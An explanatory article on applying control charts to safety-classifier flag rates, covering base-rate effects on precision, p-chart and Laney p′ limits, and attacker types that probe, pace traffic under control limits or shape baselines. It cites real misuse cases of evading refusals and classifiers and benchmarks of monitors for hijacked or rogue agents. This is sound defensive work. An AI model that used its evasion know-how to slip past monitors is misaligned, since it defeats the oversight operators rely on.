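# Statistical process control for safety classifiers facing adaptive attackers

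## Flag rates, control charts and adaptive attackers

Statistical process control is a set of methods for watching a repeated process and deciding when its output has changed by more than chance would explain. Engineers developed it for factories in the 1920s. Its main tool is the control chart, a plot of a measurement over time with limits drawn around the usual level.

Companies that run large AI models have a similar process. They pass their traffic through a safety classifier (also called a guardrail), a model that labels each request or response as harmful or harmless. The flag rate is the share of traffic it labels harmful each day. Charting this rate takes almost no effort, and a sudden change may mean that an attack has begun or that the classifier has stopped working properly. But some of the people sending the traffic want harmful requests to get through, and they can change what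 they send.

### What a safety classifier does to a request

A classifier can check the main model's inputs, its outputs, or both. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that Uber runs around its customer-facing AI agents. The system checks each request before the agent acts on it and each reply before the user sees it. Each check returns one verdict, allow or block, and Uber aims to return 90% of verdicts within a tenth of a second.

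Other systems work in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, describes a first classifier that uses little compute, reads all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a stronger classifier, which makes the final decision. A later version of the same design flagged 0.05% of production traffic after all stages. Both figures are flag rates in a sense, so a flag rate is hard to interpret without knowing which stage produced it.

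Every verdict has one of four outcomes. The classifier can flag a harmful request (a true positive) or pass it (a false negative, or missed attack). It can flag a harmless request (a false positive) or pass it (a true negative). Three numbers determine how often each outcome occurs:

- the detection rate, r, is the share of truly harmful traffic that the classifier flags, which statisticians call recall;
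- the false-positive rate, a, is the share of harmless traffic that the classifier flags;
- the attack prevalence, π, is the share of all traffic that is truly harmful.

Take a service that receives one million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks, so that π is 0.01%. Its classifier has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. A typical day looks like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
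|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | about 5,000 | about 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | about 5,090 | about 994,910 | 1,000,000 |

The flag rate is about 0.51%, and fewer than 2% of flags point to an attack. This happens even though the classifier is not a bad one, because harmless requests outnumber attacks ten thousand to one. Even a small error rate on harmless requests produces far more false positives than true positives, so the daily flag count is nearly a count of false positives.

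The false-positive rate used here is roughly realistic. Cunningham and colleagues note that the earlier generation of Anthropic's classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic, and when attacks are this rare, the flag rate nearly equals a. Uber reports wrongly blocking less than 1% in production. Off-the-shelf classifiers can do much worse. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, a content classifier from Meta, wrongly blocked 9% of harmless items on one curated test set. At that rate, a million requests a day would produce about 90,000 false positives.

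The detection rate is harder to estimate because it depends on the attacks. In the same tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 85% of the curated violations but only 54% of a set of malicious instructions aimed at tool-using agents. A detection rate of, say, 90% therefore describes one mix of attacks at one time. It can drop because someone changed the system or because the attacks improved, and either drop counts as detector decay.

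### Shewhart's chart

Walter Shewhart introduced the control chart in a memo of about one page that he wrote at Bell Laboratories in May 1924. The company buried amplifiers and other telephone equipment underground, where repairs were expensive, and its engineers wanted more uniform products. They had already found that adjusting a process after every bad item made the output more variable.

Shewhart separated two sorts of variation. Common-cause variation comes from the many small influences that always act on a process. Special-cause variation comes from something new, such as a worn part or a bad batch of material. Only special-cause variation justifies stopping to investigate. For a safety classifier, the common causes include the daily mix of users, languages and topics. A special cause might be a new version of the classifier, a change to its threshold, a news story that prompts thousands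 of people to ask about the same poison, or an attack.

The chart turns this distinction into a rule. Its centre line marks the usual level of the charted quantity, with control limits conventionally set three standard deviations above and below. A point beyond either limit is an alarm. If the flags in the running example were independent of one another, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 71, and the limits would be near 4,880 and 5,300. (Real traffic usually varies more than that.) With these limits, a day with 5,400 flags would raise an alarm. So would a day with 4,700, which could happen if the classifier had silently stopped running on part of the traffic.

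Control limits describe what a process does, regardless of what anyone wants it to do, so a classifier that misses 40% of attacks every day is in control in Shewhart's sense.

A defender uses a control chart in two phases. In the first, the defender removes days with known special causes from past data and uses the rest to estimate the baseline, which is the level and spread of the charted quantity when nothing is wrong. In the second, the defender plots each new period against limits computed from that baseline. If a large attack was already under way during the baseline period, the defender will compute the limits as if the attack were normal.

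Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the average number of periods before an alarm. This should be long while the process is stable, when every alarm is false, and short after a real change. With limits at three standard deviations and bell-shaped variation, a stable process crosses a limit by chance about once in 370 periods. That is about one false alarm a year on a daily chart and one every fifteen days on an hourly chart. Wider limits reduce false alarms but slow detection, and the basic Shewhart chart is already slow to detect small changes.

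### Why defenders chart flags, and what goes wrong

A defender would like to chart the detection rate itself, but that requires knowing which requests were truly harmful, and labels for live traffic are scarce. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, assume a trusted judge, either human annotators or a language model applying the written policy, that is available offline but impractical to use on every live item. In the running example, a reviewer reading passed requests at random would have to read about 100,000 of them to find each missed attack.

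Flags, by contrast, take no extra work to collect, because the classifier already produces them and a system like Uber's already logs every decision along with the version of the policy behind it. But they are indirect evidence. Pal and colleagues use block rates to pick out examples worth investigating and warn that the rates don't estimate either kind of error, which would require labelled examples. Sandoval and Topcu add that harmful traffic the classifier misses is counted as passed, so it doesn't raise the block count. The flag rate is the sum of true and false positives, rπ + a(1 − π), and doesn't include missed attacks.

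Factory engineers rely on indirect measures too, but the processes they monitor don't respond to being measured. When the cams on a cereal-packing machine wear down, the boxes get heavier whether or not anyone is plotting their weight. The usual run-length calculations also assume that the process doesn't respond, so a change of a given size occurs and persists until the chart signals. Part of a flag count, however, comes from people who decide how many requests to send, when, in what words and from which accounts. An adaptive attacker is one who changes behaviour in response to the classifier or the monitoring, and can therefore choose the size of the change with the alarm in mind.

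### Four kinds of attacker

How much this matters depends on what the attacker knows and controls.

An indifferent attacker ignores monitoring and sends whatever volume suits their purpose. A control chart works against this attacker as it does in a factory, with its usual limits of sensitivity.

A probing attacker sees only whether the service blocked each request. Pal and colleagues design for roughly this case, an outsider with unlimited queries who can read every response but cannot see the system's internals. Such an attacker can learn which requests pass and then keep to those. The flags then stop, even if the attacker never considered the control chart.

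Attackers are more conspicuous while searching for a vulnerability than after finding one. When Anthropic had people attack its previous-generation classifiers, they found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, or about one per 53,000. A search on that scale could show up clearly on a control chart if it happened in a day, but only faintly if it took months.

A chart-aware attacker also knows the charting rule, meaning which quantity the defender plots, over what period, and where the limits lie. The attacker might learn this from an employee or a leaked document, or correctly guess that the defender kept the textbook settings. The attacker can then work out how much extra flagged traffic would stay within the limits. Defenders can treat this as a worst case, since an attacker with the same resources and less knowledge should do no better.

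A baseline-shaping attacker can influence the data used to compute the control limits by sending traffic while the defender is estimating or updating the baseline. The defender then measures later attacks against a level the attacker helped set. This takes patience and enough traffic to affect the baseline.

### How adaptive real attackers are

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat-research group, published an analysis of prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor had left on attackers' machines. The logs give an unusually direct view of attackers' methods because they record what attackers typed. Most of the prompts were unsophisticated. Attackers typically said they had permission or owned the target, and the model went ahead. Talos found no elaborate encoding or trickery.

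A minority of actors adapted more, some by splitting risky work across sessions and files, and one by switching to an uncensored model after the first one refused. The operators of an intrusion toolkit called Hephaestus divided each operation among more than a dozen narrow agents with blandly worded tasks, and Talos found almost no sign of a model objecting. A safety classifier judging those requests one at a time might well have found little to flag.

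These logs are limited evidence for a defender who runs a control chart. Talos mostly observed models' own refusals, not separate classifiers, and none of the evasion methods it lists involves pacing traffic to hold a total steady. The sample also probably overrepresents careless attackers, since Talos found the material because attackers had exposed it online through their own security mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Some of them were skilled developers, but people who protect their logs are also more likely to think about monitoring.

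AI companies' own investigations show more deliberate behaviour. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who used each ChatGPT account for one conversation about one small improvement before abandoning it for another. OpenAI still caught the activity. Spreading requests over many accounts keeps the flag count for each account low but doesn't reduce the total across accounts. In a separate case, OpenAI reports that an operator whose direct requests were refused asked for harmless-looking building blocks instead, which lowers the total number of flags.

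There is also evidence that some attackers will spend money to disguise traffic in bulk. It comes from distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, which some firms do covertly through fake accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests, which Anthropic interprets as an attempt to make detection harder. Many distillation requests look innocent individually, so a classifier for harmful content might flag none of them.

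Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the clearest example of systematic probing. An AI lab sent over 12,000 trial requests, each using a different technique to extract the hidden reasoning of Anthropic's model Claude. Most failed, and the lab built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. In the same investigations, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until it went undetected. The loop of testing and revising is the same, although security products are a different kind of detector from safety classifiers.

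A platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude began using other companies' more permissive models for biology prompts that Claude would refuse, and its developers wrote a test that failed if such a prompt reached Claude. A flag-rate chart is especially poorly suited to this case because the diversion removes the requests that a classifier would have flagged. The flag rate drifts down, if it changes at all, while the operator keeps using the service. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

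Some actors can also send enough traffic to distort a baseline. Anthropic says the Chinese company Alibaba ran a distillation campaign that peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, three times the total traffic in the running example. The campaign aimed to harvest reasoning, not to shift control limits.

Anthropic says it chose these cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical misuse. Its sample therefore leans towards capable attackers, while Talos's probably leans towards careless ones. Together, the samples suggest that most attackers are indifferent or probe casually, and that a few well-resourced ones probe methodically and hide in other people's traffic. None of the operations described here shows an attacker who knew a charting rule or tried to shift a baseline. This is only weak evidence that such attackers don't exist, because a successful one would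 have raised no alarm and companies can publish only the cases they caught.

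## What a change in the flag rate can and cannot show

The flag rate f adds true positives, which depend on the attack prevalence π and the detection rate r, to false positives, which depend mostly on the false-positive rate a:

f = πr + (1 − π)a

In the running example, attacks contribute 0.009% and harmless requests 0.5%, so the flag rate f is 0.509%. The defender can read f from the logs every day, but wants to know whether π has risen or r has fallen.

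### One equation, three unknowns

Epidemiologists use the same equation. A diagnostic test detects most infected people but also gives a positive result for some healthy ones, and a survey measures only the total share of positives. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, point out that this model has three unknowns and the survey provides only one piece of information about them. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only measures f more precisely.

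All five of these days would put practically the same point on a flag-rate chart:

| Attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Flags | Missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 0.500% | 5,090 | 10 |
| 100 | 0% | 0.509% | 5,090 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.500% | 5,085 | 910 |
| 1,216 | 90% | 0.400% | 5,090 | 122 |
| 0 | – | 0.509% | 5,090 | 0 |

A defender who knew r and a could solve for the attack prevalence: π = (f − a) / (r − a). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) derives it and applies it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, and the corrected estimate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error is larger than the estimate mainly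 because the study that validated the test included only 32 people without HIV.

The correction is even more fragile for a safety classifier. With f at 0.509%, r at 90% and a at exactly 0.50%, it correctly gives 100 attacks a day. If the defender believes that a is 0.49%, the estimate rises to about 212, and if the defender believes that it is 0.51%, the estimate falls to minus 12. Edwards and colleagues treat an impossible result like this as a sign that the assumed error rates don't fit the data. But underestimating a by just 2% more than doubles the estimate without producing an impossible result that would reveal the error.

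The defender also cannot safely take r and a from a benchmark. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and they advise considerable caution with figures from the test's manufacturer. For a safety classifier, the population includes people who are trying to make it less accurate.

Extra tests can supply the missing information. Three tests with independent errors, given to the same people, provide seven independent counts for seven unknowns. Two tests given to two populations with different prevalences provide six counts for six unknowns. A defender could also run several classifiers on the same traffic. But Lewis and Torgerson warn that tests with a shared biological basis may not err independently, and classifiers trained on similar examples probably miss many of the same attacks.

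By reviewing a sample of flags, the defender can estimate how many are true, which in the running example is 90 a day. This gives the product πr but not π or r separately, because 90 true flags could come from 100 attacks at a detection rate of 90% or from 1,000 attacks at 9%. To distinguish these cases, the defender needs evidence about requests the classifier did not flag.

### What moves the count

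The three unknowns affect the chart by very different amounts. In the running example, a one-point fall in the detection rate, from 90% to 89%, removes one flag a day, while an equal rise in the false-positive rate, from 0.5% to 1.5%, adds about 10,000.

These changes have to stand out from chance variation. With n independent requests, the daily count of flags has a variance of nf(1 − f), so its standard deviation is about 71. The table compares several events with that standard deviation. The last column gives the number of attacks that get through on a day when each event happens, compared with 10 on a normal day.

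| Event | Change in daily flags | In standard deviations | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks double, using the same methods | +90 | +1.3 | 20 |
| The classifier blocks 5,000 probing requests | +5,000 | +70 | 10, plus any probes that pass |
| A news story or new users raise a from 0.5% to 0.6% | +1,000 | +14 | 10 |
| An attacker sends 1,000 extra attacks and all pass | 0 | 0 | 1,010 |
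| Better evasion halves r, from 90% to 45% | −45 | −0.6 | 55 |
| The classifier stops catching attacks altogether | −90 | −1.3 | 100 |
| All the attackers leave | −90 | −1.3 | 0 |
| Harmless traffic changes and a falls from 0.5% to 0.4% | −1,000 | −14 | 10 |
| The classifier stops running on a tenth of traffic | −509 | −7 | 19 |

Even if the classifier missed every attack, the daily flag count would fall by only 1.3 standard deviations. The chance of an alarm on the first day would be about 4%, and the average wait for one would be about 25 days, by which time about 2,500 attacks would have got through. The count would fall by the same amount if every attacker left, so a low-count alarm could not show which had happened.

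Total failure is easier to detect at a service with more traffic or a lower false-positive rate. The expected loss of flags grows in proportion to traffic, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of traffic. At ten million requests a day and the same rates, total failure would remove 900 flags against a standard deviation of 225, or four standard deviations. A service with 100,000 requests a day would have almost no chance of detecting the failure, since it would lose nine flags against a standard deviation of 23. If the false-positive rate in the running example were 0.05%, close to what Anthropic's later classifier system achieved, the daily count would be about 590 with a standard deviation of 24, and the loss of 90 flags would probably raise an alarm on the first day.

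These figures all assume that flags are independent. Real traffic varies more than that assumption predicts (overdispersion), which makes every change in the table harder to distinguish from noise.

### Blocked attempts and successful ones

Suppose an attacker spends Monday trying different wordings, and the classifier blocks 5,000 of them. The daily flag count is then 70 standard deviations above normal. By Tuesday the attacker has found a wording that works and sends 1,000 requests with it. All of them pass, so the flag count returns to its normal level of about 5,090.

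The number of harmful requests getting through rose from 10 a day to 1,010 on the same day that the chart returned to normal. Someone looking only at the chart would probably conclude that the classifier had repelled an attack. Sandoval and Topcu describe this blind spot in block rates. The chart would look the same if the attacker had given up on Monday night, so the accounts behind a spike still deserve attention after it ends.

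The direction of a change in the flag rate can be misleading. A classifier that gets better at detection flags more of the same traffic, while attackers who get better at evasion reduce the number of flags. A company that treats a falling flag rate as a sign of better safety could therefore mistake a decline in detection for an improvement. It could also read a rise as a sign of worse safety when the classifier is successfully blocking a large campaign.

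### How little a single flag proves

The flag-rate equation also determines how much a reviewer can learn from one flag. The share of flags that are true is called precision, and Bayes' rule gives it as

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)a)

The denominator is simply the flag rate. In the running example precision is 90 divided by 5,090, or 1.8%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. People tend to expect a much higher figure because they think about the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the disease is. Psychologists call this the base-rate fallacy.

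Axelsson then applied the argument to software that monitors computer systems for break-ins. He imagined a small installation with a few dozen users that produced 1,000,000 audit records a day. Two intrusions a day each left traces in about 10 records, so about 20 of the million records came from intrusions. One security officer, who probably had other duties, handled the alarms.

| Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
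|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001% | 66% |
| 70% | 0.001% | 58% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 2% |

Cutting the detection rate from 100% to 70% lowers precision by only eight percentage points. Raising the false-positive rate to one in a thousand makes nearly all alarms false, even for a detector that never misses. At that rate the officer would receive about 100 false alarms a day (Axelsson counted ten records as one event, so there were 100,000 events a day to judge). One person could in principle check them all, but Axelsson thought the officer would learn to ignore them. He cited research on power station and paper mill operators which suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm when only about half its signals are false.

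Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He compared published test results with the false-positive rate he required. Detectors that looked for unusual behaviour had rates at least ten times too high, while some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the requirement. He acknowledged that his prevalence figures were assumptions and that the result depends on what counts as a single event. For a safety classifier, the equivalent choice is whether to judge each request, each conversation or each account.

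Axelsson also calculated the probability that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm, which matters more for missed attacks. He found that it is close to 100% whatever the detection rate. In the running example, 99.999% of passed requests are harmless. If the classifier stopped catching attacks, the figure would still be 99.99%. A company could truthfully report either figure, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the classifier works.

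### Precision measured in 2026

Safety classifiers and monitors built on language models are far more capable than the intrusion detectors of 2000, but their precision still depends on the ratio of r to a, multiplied by the ratio of attacks to harmless requests. *HALLMARK* (2026) shows the same effect in tools that check citations for fabrications. If 2% of citations were bad, 24 of every 25 flags from GPT-5.1 would be false. The tools ranked the same at every prevalence, so a benchmark can identify the better tool without showing whether it is good enough to use.

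Many benchmarks make detectors look more precise than they would be in practice, because they include far more attacks than a real service would receive. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised AI agents and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples. They then tested detectors and calculated how precise they would be if attacks were rarer. One simple trained detector scored a random hijacked session higher than a random harmless one 88% of the time. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% were hijacked, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

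AlignmentCheck is a published monitor that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. On recorded runs from the AgentDojo benchmark, with attacks making up 2% of sessions, its precision was 9.6% with a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 and 32% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Claude caught slightly fewer attacks but wrongly flagged only 3.8% of harmless sessions, compared with 17.3% for Llama. Claude did better overall on this benchmark, but it produced more false alerts than Llama on another.

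*StepShield* (2026) tests monitors for rogue agents. With rogue behaviour in 8.1% of cases, a language-model judge had a precision of 60%, while a fixed-rule monitor that matched patterns had a precision of only 8.9% because it flagged 78% of harmless cases.

*StepShield* calls 8.1% realistic, and *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a similar figure of 8%, based on the share of malicious queries in collections of real chatbot conversations. In *PreAct-Bench*, monitors predict from an agent's early steps whether it will go on to do something unethical. GPT-5.4 had the highest precision, with no false flags, but it missed 31% of the unethical cases. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller open model from Google, missed only 14%, but about two thirds of its flags were false. No monitor had both a precision of at least 70% and a miss rate of at most 25%.

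Perfect precision on the benchmark does not rule out low precision when attacks are rare. The benchmark has at most 1,000 harmless cases, so a monitor with a true false-positive rate of 0.3% could classify all of them correctly. If attacks made up 0.01% of traffic, that rate would reduce GPT-5.4's precision to about 2%.

The next table applies the measured error rates to the prevalence in the running example. The last column is an extrapolation that assumes the error rates would stay the same in ordinary traffic.

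| Monitor | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision in the study | Precision at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *StepShield*, language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% (at 8.1%) | 0.17% |
| *StepShield*, pattern rules | 86% | 78% | 8.9% (at 8.1%) | 0.01% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, trained detector | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% (at 2%) | 0.04% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% (at 2%) | 0.05% |
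| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32% (at 2%) | 0.23% |
| Running example | 90% | 0.5% | – | 1.8% |

The running example has the highest precision only because its false-positive rate is much lower. That rate would have to fall from 0.5% to about 0.009% for precision to reach 50%.

A better model doesn't automatically have a low enough false-positive rate. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) tested whether language models could detect covert manipulation in other models' answers without being told what kind to expect. GPT-5.4 wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers, compared with 19% for the older GPT-4.1, but it missed 27% of the manipulative ones, compared with 20%. The paper concludes that more capable models don't close the gap. Its evidence supports a narrower claim, because halving the false-positive rate nearly doubles precision when manipulation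 is rare, and GPT-5.4 is no longer the newest model. But at a prevalence of 0.01%, halving the rate still leaves precision far too low.

### Why harmless traffic dominates the chart

Low precision is a problem for the people who review flags. They can wait for more evidence before they act, as *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes for intrusion alarms. A control chart already pools thousands of flags, so it could work well even if 98% of them were false. If the false-positive rate never changed, the defender could subtract the 5,000 false positives expected each day, and only random variation in the count would obscure the true positives.

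The chart has a different problem, which is that the false-positive rate does change. A drift from 0.50% to 0.51% adds 100 flags a day, more than all the true positives together. More traffic reduces counting noise relative to the total, but it doesn't stop this drift. On an ordinary day, then, most of the movement in the flag rate comes from harmless traffic. (A day of mass probing is the obvious exception.)

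A change in the mix of harmless traffic can move the flag rate even if the number of attacks stays the same. Abbasi and colleagues' trained detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions and 38.7% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. Changing only the mix of these sessions moved its precision at 2% prevalence from 3.9% to 11.7%. At that prevalence, it would raise about 15 true alerts per 1,000 sessions. If the hard sessions' share of harmless traffic rose by ten percentage points, it would raise about 26 more false alerts.

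The same kind of shift affects a safety classifier when, for instance, a security company signs up and its engineers start asking about vulnerabilities in their own systems. Their requests use much of the vocabulary that attackers use, so the flag rate rises even though no attack has begun and the classifier works as it did before.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Pinterest, the image-sharing company, has run daily in production for over a year. It samples content in a way that represents what users saw, and a language model labels the sample. Sampling avoids many of the weaknesses of counting flags, but the labelling model still makes errors, so the measured rate follows the same equation. If 0.1% of views go to violating content and the model wrongly labels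 0.1% of the rest as violating, about half the violations it reports are false.

Dobi and colleagues therefore treat any unusual rise as suspect until someone has checked it. They watch the false-positive rate at least as closely as the detection rate. As a rule of thumb, they start correcting the published figure once false positives reach about a tenth of it. In the running example, false positives make up 98% of the flag rate. Pinterest's practice is good evidence that a company can monitor rare violations every day if it keeps checking labels against human judgement. It is weaker evidence about deliberate evasion, because the system measures what users see and the paper doesn't test it against people trying to fool the labelling model.

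### What flag rates do reveal

None of this makes the chart useless. It costs almost nothing and can expose several serious problems within a day. With independent flags and limits at three standard deviations, the chart in the running example has about an even chance of raising an alarm on the first day of any of these:

- **An outage** in which the classifier stops running on about 4% of traffic. If it stops altogether, the count falls to zero.
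- **A faulty release**, such as a wrongly set threshold, that moves the false-positive rate from 0.50% to 0.52%.
- **Mass probing** that adds about 240 attacks, if the classifier blocks them at its usual rate of 90%.
- **A change in users**, for example when a new group sends 1% of all requests and the classifier wrongly flags 2.6% of them.

In practice the changes would have to be somewhat larger, because real traffic varies more, but they are often large enough. A broken data feed or a badly chosen threshold can easily halve or double the flag rate, and a careless attacker with a script can send thousands of requests in an hour.

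The chart can detect outages and faulty releases because the classifier flags thousands of harmless requests every day, and most technical faults change that number. The number doesn't help detect a fault that affects only attacks. If a retrained classifier stops recognising one kind of harmful request, or attackers find a wording it doesn't recognise, it can still flag the same 5,000 harmless requests a day.

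## Setting the baseline and control limits

In the running example, the centre line of 5,090 flags and the standard deviation of 71 come from assumed rates. On a live service, the defender has to estimate both from past traffic. The defender chooses a period, collects data, removes days disrupted by known causes, estimates the centre and spread, sets limits, and tests the limits on quiet days not used in the estimates. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) argues that people learn most about a process during this work, although most research concerns the monitoring that follows.

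### Collecting and cleaning the data

The defender first decides how much time each point on the chart should cover. Hourly points reveal an outage sooner, while daily points are less noisy and less correlated with their neighbours. However, Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that long periods lose information. The defender can run both an hourly and a daily chart if they accept the false alarms from both.

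For each period, the defender records the number of requests, the number of flags and the classifier version. All the flags should come from the same stage of the system. Both counts should exclude traffic that doesn't come from users, such as load tests and the company's own attack exercises.

The defender then removes days with a known special cause. Evidence of that cause should come from outside the chart, for instance from a release log, an outage report or a confirmed attack. A high count is a reason to look for a cause, but if nobody finds one, the day stays in, because removing valid data biases the estimates. Suppose daily counts follow a bell curve and the defender deletes every day more than two standard deviations from the mean. The remaining days have a standard deviation 12% too small, and limits based on it would produce a false alarm about once in 120 days instead of once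 in 370.

A new classifier version usually needs a new baseline. *ClinGuard* (2026), a design for supervising AI in clinical coordination, re-establishes its baseline whenever the policies or the acting model change. To avoid a gap in monitoring after each release, a defender can first run the new version in shadow mode, where it classifies live traffic but its verdicts have no effect. Pal and colleagues compare shadow and active policies to find cases worth investigating, and the same logs could supply a baseline. That baseline would be provisional because users whose requests are blocked may rephrase them and try again, which can produce more flags than the shadow run did.

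### The p-chart

The standard control chart for a proportion is the p-chart. Its limits are

p ± 3√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the baseline flag rate (all flags in the baseline divided by all requests) and n is the number of requests in the period. In the running example, p is 0.509% and n is one million. The square root comes to 0.0071%, so the limits are 0.488% and 0.530%, or about 4,877 and 5,303 flags. Each day has its own limits if traffic varies. A Sunday with 500,000 requests would have limits of 0.479% and 0.539%.

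The formula assumes that requests are independent and that each has the same chance of a flag. It allows for chance variation within a day but not for any difference between days. As the daily number of requests, n, grows, the limits narrow until ordinary differences between days fall outside them.

*A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* (2023) describes a circuit-board factory that inspected 200,000 to 400,000 strips a day. On a p-chart, 23 of its first 25 days were outside the limits, but a thorough investigation found no special cause. The same problem appears in 20 weeks of figures from emergency departments in Britain's National Health Service, reprinted in *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*. The departments saw about 280,000 patients a week, on average 95.3% of them within four hours. The p-chart limits would be about 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall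 outside them.

### Why live traffic varies more than the formula allows

Requests to an AI service are not independent, because one user often sends many similar ones. If flags always came in groups of four, the standard deviation of the daily count would double, from 71 to 142. (In general it grows with the square root of the group size.)

Conversations alone probably have a smaller effect than this. In 12 hours of traffic to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, *ServeGen* (2025) found that 188,986 of 1.96 million requests belonged to 57,205 multi-turn conversations, or about 3.3 requests each. Even if a classifier flagged all or none of the requests in each conversation, the standard deviation would rise by only about a tenth, assuming conversations of equal length.

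Heavy users matter more because a single one can shift the daily count of flagged requests. In *A Year in LLM Serving*, Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users of a company that hosts AI models. Most users sent few requests, but a small number sent a great many, possibly through automated applications or services that forward other people's requests. If one such customer starts a job of 5,000 harmless requests and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, the daily count rises by 500.

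Traffic also varies by time of day, day of the week and season. Nixon and colleagues found that volume peaked on weekday afternoons and evenings (UTC) and fell overnight and at weekends. Volume alone would not move the flag rate, but the subjects people ask about change too. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's assistant Copilot and found that programming was more common than games on weekdays and less common at weekends, religion and philosophy rose at night, and some school subjects declined in summer. A classifier that wrongly flags programming questions more often than questions about games will therefore have a weekly cycle in its flag rate. Neither study measured flag rates, so a defender must measure the cycle in their own logs.

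### What a 3% variation does

Suppose the underlying flag rate varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 3% of its average. That is about 153 flags, on top of the 71 from chance. The two are independent, so their variances add:

√(71² + 153²) ≈ 168

The next table shows what happens if the defender keeps the p-chart limits or widens them to three times the new standard deviation.

| | Independent flags, p-chart limits | 3% variation, p-chart limits | 3% variation, wider limits |
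|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 71 | 168 | 168 |
| Control limits | 4,877 to 5,303 | 4,877 to 5,303 | 4,585 to 5,595 |
| Average time between false alarms | 370 days | 5 days | 370 days |
| Average wait for an alarm if the classifier stops catching attacks | 25 days | 4 days | 140 days |

With the p-chart limits, an alarm comes every five days when nothing is wrong and every four days when the classifier misses every attack, so an alarm is almost no evidence of a failure. The wider limits fix the false alarms, but losing all 90 true flags then lowers the count by only about half a standard deviation, and about 14,000 attacks would get through before an alarm, on average. Attackers could also send more without setting off an alarm, because on an average day it would take about 560 extra attacks, caught at the usual rate of 90%, to reach the upper limit, compared with about 240 under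 the p-chart limits.

Higher volume helps little when the total number of flags varies by 3% between days. At a service with ten million requests a day, total failure lowers the number of flags by only 0.58 standard deviations, compared with four without that variation. More traffic cannot raise this above 0.59, because total failure removes only the true flags, which are 1.8% of the total.

### Laney's correction

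The statistician David Laney proposed a simple way to widen the limits by the right amount. The p-chart assumes how much days should vary, while his p′ chart (pronounced "p prime") measures it. Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, describes the calculation:

1. For each baseline day, take the difference between that day's flag rate and p, and divide it by √(p(1 − p)/n). The result, z, is the day's distance from the centre in p-chart standard deviations.
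2. Find the absolute difference between each z and the one before it. Average these differences, called moving ranges, and divide by 1.128. The result is σz.
3. Set the limits at p ± 3σz√(p(1 − p)/n).

The constant 1.128 is the average distance between two random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. If flags are independent, σz is therefore about 1 and the limits match those of the p-chart. In the running example with 3% variation, σz is about 2.4 if each day's rate is independent of the last. For the hospital figures, σz is 10.6, which moves the limits to about 94.0% and 96.6%, so all 20 weeks fall inside them.

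A defender can check whether the correction is necessary by dividing the observed variance of the daily counts by the variance that the p-chart assumes. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a hospital quality project, used a similar test before choosing a p′ chart. With 60 independent baseline days and no overdispersion, the ratio would usually lie between about 0.7 and 1.4. With 3% variation, it would be about 5.6. *The I′-chart* notes that the p-chart's assumption usually holds well enough when counts are low, so classifiers that flag very little may pass the test.

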